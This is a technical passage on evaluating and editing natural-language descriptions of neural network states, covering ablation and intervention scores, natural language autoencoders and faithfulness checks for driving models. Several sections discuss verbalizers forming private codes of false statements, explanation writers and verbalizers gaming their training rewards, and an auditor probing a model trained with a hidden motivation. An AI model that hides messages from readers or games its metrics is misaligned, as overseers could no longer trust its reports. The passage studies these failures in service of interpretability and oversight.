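Both intervals assume that the steps are independent, which they aren't. A reader who learns from the description that the agent is walking to the usual corner may correct ten predictions in a row. These ten successes all come from one fact about one episode, so they are weaker evidence than ten successes in different episodes.

The ICC can measure this too, if the experimenter treats episodes as the groups and scores each step as +1 for a corrected prediction, −1 for a spoiled one and 0 otherwise. With $m$ steps in every episode and an ICC of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. If each of the 20 episodes in the maze recording has 50 steps, even an ICC of 0.1 multiplies the standard error by 2.4, and the interval for the 6-point gain becomes 0.9 to 11.1. An ICC of 0.2 widens the interval enough to include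 zero.

Resampling whole episodes is usually simpler. A program picks 20 episodes at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and computes the gain on all their steps. It does this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each step keeps both of its predictions, so the comparison stays paired.

Suppose two of 20 episodes account for the whole net improvement of 60 steps, and corrections and errors cancel out in each of the others. If we resample whole episodes, about 12% of the resampled sets would contain neither episode and show no gain, so the interval would start at zero. Resampling single steps would almost never reveal that the gain depends on two episodes, because nearly every set would include many steps from both.

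Intervals computed from only twenty episodes tend to be too narrow. Recording more episodes helps more than recording longer ones. The interval also leaves out variation due to the choice of describer, examples and reader, so the experimenter has to repeat the test with new draws of each to measure how much those choices matter.

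## Rebuilding and editing the internal state from its description

In the tests so far, the experimenter compares a reader's predictions with a recording and never changes the agent. In a stronger test, the experimenter turns the description back into numbers, puts them into the network and runs the network again. If it behaves much as before, the description has probably captured the part of the activity that matters for behaviour.

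### Putting the predicted activity into the network

Bills and colleagues did this with single neurons, using a second score, called ablation scoring, alongside the correlation. The reader again predicts a neuron's activity from its description. The experimenter then runs GPT-2 XL with the predicted values in place of the real ones and measures how much the output changes. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* treats ablation scoring, rather than correlation, as the gold standard.

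Many neurons barely affect the output whatever their value, so a small change means little by itself. The experimenter therefore also runs the network with the neuron fixed at its average. Oikarinen and Weng adapted the score to image classifiers:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \left|L(f_{\text{pred}}(x)) - L(f(x))\right|}{\sum_x \left|L(f_{\text{mean}}(x)) - L(f(x))\right|}$$

The loss $L$ measures how far the network's output is from the correct label of image $x$. Here $f$ is the unmodified network, $f_{\text{pred}}$ is the network with the neuron's values replaced by the predicted ones, and $f_{\text{mean}}$ is the network with the neuron fixed at its average. A score of 1 means using the predicted values doesn't change the loss, and 0 means they are no better than the average. Unlike the correlation, this score needs predictions on the neuron's own scale, so Oikarinen and Weng first rescaled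 them using a separate set of images.

The scores were very low. In ResNet-50, the three earlier description methods averaged between 0.01 and 0.02, and the weighted sums of concepts averaged 0.04 and 0.07. Oikarinen and Weng note that most of the GPT-2 descriptions also scored close to 0 on random text.

Part of the reason is that, even after the best rescaling, predictions with a correlation of $r$ have a typical error of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the error of always predicting the average. The best weighted sums had a correlation of 0.38, which makes their typical error about 7% smaller than that of always predicting the average. An ablation score of 0.07 is therefore about what one would expect.

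The descriptions also tend to cover the wrong cases. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero and measured the effect on every image. Of the 50,000 images, the 15 that activated a neuron most accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect on average, and the top tenth of images accounted for 31%. A describer who sees only the top images has no evidence about most of what the neuron does.

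The average is also a weak baseline for a unit that rarely fires. Suppose the maze agent's output changes in proportion to the error in the unit's value, which is 1 when the unit fires and 0 otherwise. Fixing the unit at its average of 0.05 gives a total error of 95 over the 1,000 steps. With the false description "holds the key", the rescaled prediction is 0.25 on the 200 steps with the key and 0 elsewhere, so the total error is 75 and the score is 1 − 75/95, or 0.21. But setting the unit to 0 on every step, which requires no description, gives a total error of only 50 and a score of 0.47.

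If nothing later in the network uses the unit, both sums are zero and the score is undefined. The score also doesn't test claims about the unit's purpose, because the reader only has to predict when the unit fires.

### Changing a unit and describing the effect

Intervention scoring does test claims about what a unit does. Paulo and colleagues had a language model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once while they changed the activity of a feature. Another model then judged how probable a description of the feature's effect was, given each text. The score is the average difference:

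$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{changed text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

Here $z$ is the description. If the judge assigns four times the probability to "produces words about reputation" after reading the changed text, that prompt contributes log 4, or about 1.4. If the probability stays the same, the prompt contributes 0.

A strong enough change can make the model repeat a single word, which is very easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared features only at equal strength, measured by how much the change shifts the model's next-token probabilities. Their controls were features from an autoencoder with random parameters and trained features with randomly assigned descriptions. Trained features with their own descriptions scored higher than both.

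These descriptions are written to predict effects, unlike the ones Huang and colleagues tested. An experimenter could switch on the maze unit while the agent is in a corridor and see whether it heads for the nearest door. But the result might not apply to normal behaviour, because the unit never fires in that corridor on its own.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder rebuilds a whole internal state from text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026 for language models, where the state is the list of numbers at one layer and one token. The autoencoder has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study.

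The verbalizer writes the description, which is a few short paragraphs long. Its prompt asks what a list of numbers means and contains a placeholder token. The researchers scale the recorded state and use it to replace the numbers that normally represent this token.

The reconstructor receives only that text. It is a copy of the model cut off after the layer the state came from. A learned linear formula converts the reconstructor's activity at the last token of the prompt into the rebuilt state.

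If $h$ is the original state and $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt one, the loss is the average squared distance between them. The usual score, the fraction of variance explained (FVE), compares this with the loss from always guessing the average state $\bar{h}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

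If guessing the average gives a loss of 10 and the rebuilt states give a loss of 3, the FVE is 0.7.

The FVE covers every number in the state, so a description can leave out an important detail with almost no drop in its FVE. Suppose a maze agent has a state of 1,536 numbers that all vary equally, and one of them encodes whether the agent holds the key. That number accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance. A description that never mentions the key could still have an FVE above 0.99.

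#### How the two parts learn

Training from scratch didn't work, because the verbalizer had never received a state in this form and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both parts on example texts first. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read passages cut off at random points and wrote what a language model would probably be thinking at the cut. The verbalizer learned to produce these texts from the states, and the reconstructor learned to produce the states from the texts. After this initial training, the FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4.

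The verbalizer was then trained by reinforcement learning to describe new states, with a higher reward when the reconstructor rebuilt the state more accurately. A penalty discouraged the verbalizer from moving too far from its earlier way of writing. The reconstructor kept training on the same descriptions. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models studied.

The training doesn't require the text to be readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers wrote garbled text while the FVE went up. The warm start and the penalty keep the text readable, but they also mean the verbalizer starts out imitating Claude's guesses.

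#### What the descriptions reveal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether training made the descriptions more informative, using five tests in which they could work out in advance what the state should contain. Results improved for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for descriptions of Opus 4.6's states rose from 83% to 86%.

They also point out that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests. The tests can therefore compare autoencoders, but they don't show that anyone needed the state to get the answers. Comparing the results with the text-only baseline that Li and colleagues used would show how much the state added.

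*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looks for information that a model may have but can't or won't state when asked. One of its tests uses English essays by writers with nine native languages to check whether descriptions of the states of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reveal the writer's native language. This is a better test of what the state adds, but it also needs a text-only baseline because a reader might still guess the language from the essay.

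Descriptions can be useful even when many of their details are wrong. Anthropic had an AI auditor investigate a model trained to have a hidden motivation. With the descriptions but without the training data, the auditor found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when it had other tools. The auditor could check its ideas by questioning the model, so following a false lead took some time but didn't necessarily result in a wrong conclusion.

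#### Tests for private codes

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer might write "the door is red" whenever the agent has the key, and the reconstructor might learn what this means. The FVE would then be high, but the description would mislead a human reader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little, and the drop didn't grow during training. Short summaries and rewrites that removed contradictions lowered it much more, but these changes also removed information. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of private codes.

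These tests would catch a code that depends on exact wording or order, but they could miss one made of false statements. If a description falsely says "the door is red" as a code for something else, a good French translation will still say that the door is red, so the code could survive. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes made of false statements in all five runs with standard training, using small models trained on stories and marketplace scenes with known facts.

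Dingeto detected these codes with a second reconstructor that had never seen the first pair's descriptions. For the facts affected by codes, the original reconstructor depended on the stated value in 53% to 89% of cases, and the second in only 8% to 23%. Both depended on the true statements, so the second reconstructor wasn't simply worse. It isn't clear that large models develop such codes, but the same check would work on those models.

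#### False claims about the input

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions' claims about the general theme of the input text were more often right than their claims about names or quotations. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend reading for repeated themes.

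They also tested whether the reconstructor could be used to check claims in a description, by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to be much use for judging a single claim.

Using a released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, another open model, Dingeto replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% made a clear difference to the reconstruction when replaced. That figure is probably an underestimate, because a related control detected a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time. However, paraphrasing the description had little effect on the reconstruction, while masking the content words made it far worse, so the reconstruction seems to depend mainly on the general topic.

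The states themselves may contain few details. Probes recovered specific facts from them about three times less accurately than they recovered the topic. If a verbalizer has learned to write several paragraphs about every state, much of that text may therefore be guesses.

### Editing the text to change behaviour

The reconstructor also makes it possible to test a description by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then rebuilt a state from each version of the text. They added the difference between the two to the model's real state:

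$$\Delta = \hat{h}_{\text{edited}} - \hat{h}_{\text{original}}, \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The intervention worked about half the time, and some completions made little sense.

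A stricter version replaces the real state with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used the layer in which earlier work had located the planning. Adding the difference between the two rebuilt states is probably easier because their shared errors cancel out, whereas a replacement puts all the errors into the model. The plan in Opus 4.6 may also be in another layer or spread over several tokens.

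Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the push might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded. The resulting push made odd answers more common than a random push did, and the model still always answered with a number.

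This is better evidence that the description captured something the model uses, because the researchers didn't edit in the answer. However, the behaviour depends heavily on the size of the reward in the prompt, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

As a further control, the experimenter could apply the same push where the original description shouldn't fit, such as by adding the rabbit-to-mouse difference at a line break in a poem about the sea. If the model began writing about mice as often as it did in the rabbit couplet, the push would probably be introducing a new idea, and its success in the couplet would be weak evidence of a plan.

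### Training the writer against the score

Most of the scores in earlier sections were computed after the description was written. A natural language autoencoder uses its score as a reward to train the writer, so the writer learns to make whatever statements raise the score, and these may be true or false.

Yang and colleagues trained a writer this way to explain agents' actions. The writer doesn't see the action it has to explain. Language models read the preceding events and the explanation, then assign a probability to each possible action. The writer gets a higher reward when the models assign a higher probability to the action the agent actually took. It also gets credit for each sentence that raises this probability.

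The judgements of individual language models are noisy, so Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on them and used its output as the reward. Training directly on the language models' judgements lowered performance by 6.9% to 12.4%. Yang and colleagues also prove that the reward model stays within a bounded distance of the judgements people would give, under assumptions, mainly that the language models' errors are random noise of a known form. If the language models shared a belief that agents behave sensibly, it would cause systematic errors, which the proof doesn't cover.

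The reward model also learned only from cases in which the language models favoured the true action, so it has to generalize to misleading explanations without having seen any labelled as such.

The reward is computed without comparing the explanation with anything inside the agent. A writer that became good at predicting actions could therefore get a high reward by giving a convincing argument for each prediction, even if the argument didn't match the agent's real reasons.

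Rewarding a measure of truthfulness may not solve the problem either. Dingeto tried to train a verbalizer to write claims that the reconstruction depended on. The training measure improved, but a separate audit of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had mostly merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the measure counted.

The final score should therefore come from a reader that took no part in training and, if possible, from a different kind of test. For example, a writer trained to help readers predict the next action could be tested by having the experimenter edit the state. A good result could still be misleading, since two readers can share a weakness, but this would at least expose habits that only the original reader rewards.

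Dingeto's solution is to train the model under study as well, so that simple formulas can read chosen facts from its internal state. New verbalizers trained on the small synthetic models then stated those facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, the rate was only 44% to 46%, up from near zero without this training. The approach suits someone who is still training the agent and knows which facts matter, such as whether the agent holds the key.

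### Identifying a state without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that reconstruction tests only whether a description singles out the right state, not whether it is right about what the state does.

In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may use only the first part. If so, the reconstruction gets no worse when the second part is deleted or replaced with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second part does affect the reconstruction, it gets credit for moving the rebuilt state closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

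The maze unit's description could be "the agent holds the key and sees the door, and is deciding whether to go back for treasure." The first half is the true rule and may be enough to rebuild the unit's value, so the part about treasure could be made up without changing the score.

Šekrst and Geld compare this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 in which the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers suppressed the internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature hadn't played the role they thought it did, the model would probably have answered something else. Reconstruction has no comparable step that would expose a wrong account of the internal state's role.

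Some direct evidence suggests that descriptions can identify states without being very good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that descriptions identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked. Simple probes classified the same states better than the descriptions did. If most of the 1,000 states came from unrelated texts, naming the topic could often have been enough to identify the right one.

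Correctly describing a planted fact identifies what is in the state, but doesn't test a claim about what the model is doing with it. For example, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* describes how the states of models trained to hide a secret word differ from those of the original models. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

#### How far the editing results answer the argument

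The editing experiments are the strongest reply, because changing words about rewards changed the model's choice of number. Šekrst and Geld accept these results but argue that they don't support the reconstruction score. The evidence came from running the model with an altered state and watching what it did. A false phrase that led to the same rebuilt state would have received the same score.

They also offer a weaker reading of the reward experiment, that the push may work much like telling the agent in the prompt that even numbers are penalized. The state would then have some causal connection to the choice, but it might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce certain numbers.

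Further tests could distinguish these possibilities. If the edit changed a belief about rewards, the model should also answer differently when asked which numbers earn a reward, and it should act on that belief in a new task. If the edit only made odd numbers more likely, it should affect little else.

The argument seems right that reconstruction scores give little reason to trust claims about a state's role, but it doesn't show that such claims are usually false. How often they affect the reconstruction is also unknown, because the deletion test and Šekrst and Geld's discussion of it concern claims about the input text.

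Šekrst and Geld propose a check that uses the same editing method. The experimenter changes the part of the description about the state's role and rebuilds the state. If the rebuilt state doesn't change, the experimenter marks that part as unverified. Otherwise, the experimenter adds the difference to the real state and checks whether the model behaves as the edited description implies.

A failed edit is hard to interpret. The claim in the description could be false, but the reconstructor might also have translated the edit badly, or the model might store the relevant information elsewhere. The rabbit edit, for example, failed about half the time, even though other evidence supported the description. A successful edit is more informative, especially when it changes the model's behaviour in a specific way that the edited text doesn't mention.

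### Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness in robots

All of the autoencoder experiments used language models, which can already read and write. Because a maze agent can't do either, the experimenter would have to connect its state to a separate language model, as DILLO does. Someone would also have to supply the first descriptions for the warm start. If those were captions of the scene, the verbalizer would start by writing captions, and training it on reconstruction might do little to change that.

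Some robots write text before they act. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes out its reasoning and then produces a movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studied such models for driving. The text is part of the model's output, so it is neither a description of the latents nor an account written afterwards.

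Reasoning can be faithful in two ways. It is *mechanistically* faithful if the model computes its action through the written steps. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right" in the text, the planned path should turn right, and the image should not override the text. Testing this requires changing the text and running the model again.

Reasoning is *behaviourally* faithful if the observation, text and action fit together. Foutter and colleagues check five links:

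- The scene description fits the image.
- The reason for the manoeuvre fits the scene description.
- The chosen manoeuvre fits the reason.
- The planned path fits the manoeuvre.
- The planned path also fits the reason directly.

A mechanistically faithful model should pass all five checks, so failing any of them is evidence that a model isn't faithful. But a model can also pass them all by choosing its path directly from the image and writing reasons that happen to fit. Foutter and colleagues therefore call consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A good prediction score is likewise not enough to show that a description is faithful.

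#### A critic that rewards consistency

Foutter and colleagues trained a model to check the five links and used the results as part of the reward for a driving model. On about 20,000 scenes recorded in Germany, 61.4% of the driving model's outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to follow expert paths and 57.5% for one rewarded when its reasoning matched an expert's. The driving model's average distance from the expert's path was about 4% larger than that of the model trained only on paths.

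The gain in consistency calls for some caution because Gemini, a Google model, both wrote the labels used to train the critic and judged the final results. Human annotators mostly agreed with Gemini's labels on 100 examples, but the driving model may still have learned to match some of Gemini's particular biases. The critic was weakest at judging the scene description and the reason drawn from it. On those same links, the driving model trained with the critic did worse than the one rewarded for matching expert reasoning.

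An experiment that came closer to a causal test used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fallen cyclist, to 66 driving scenes. A good response had to mention the hazard and change the path because of it. The model trained with the critic did this in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with about 4.5% (about three) for the other models, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In one scene, the model trained only on paths wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up.

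Changing the image tests whether the text and the path both respond, but the model could still compute them separately. To test whether the path depends on the text, the experimenter has to change the text and leave the image alone. For descriptions of latents, the closest equivalent is to replace the real state with one rebuilt from an edited description. The agent may still recover the original information from its next observation or from another layer. In the maze, if the edited description puts the key in the right-hand room but the agent can still see it on the left, the agent may go left even though the original description was accurate. The edit is easier to interpret if the key is out of sight and the agent has to rely on memory.
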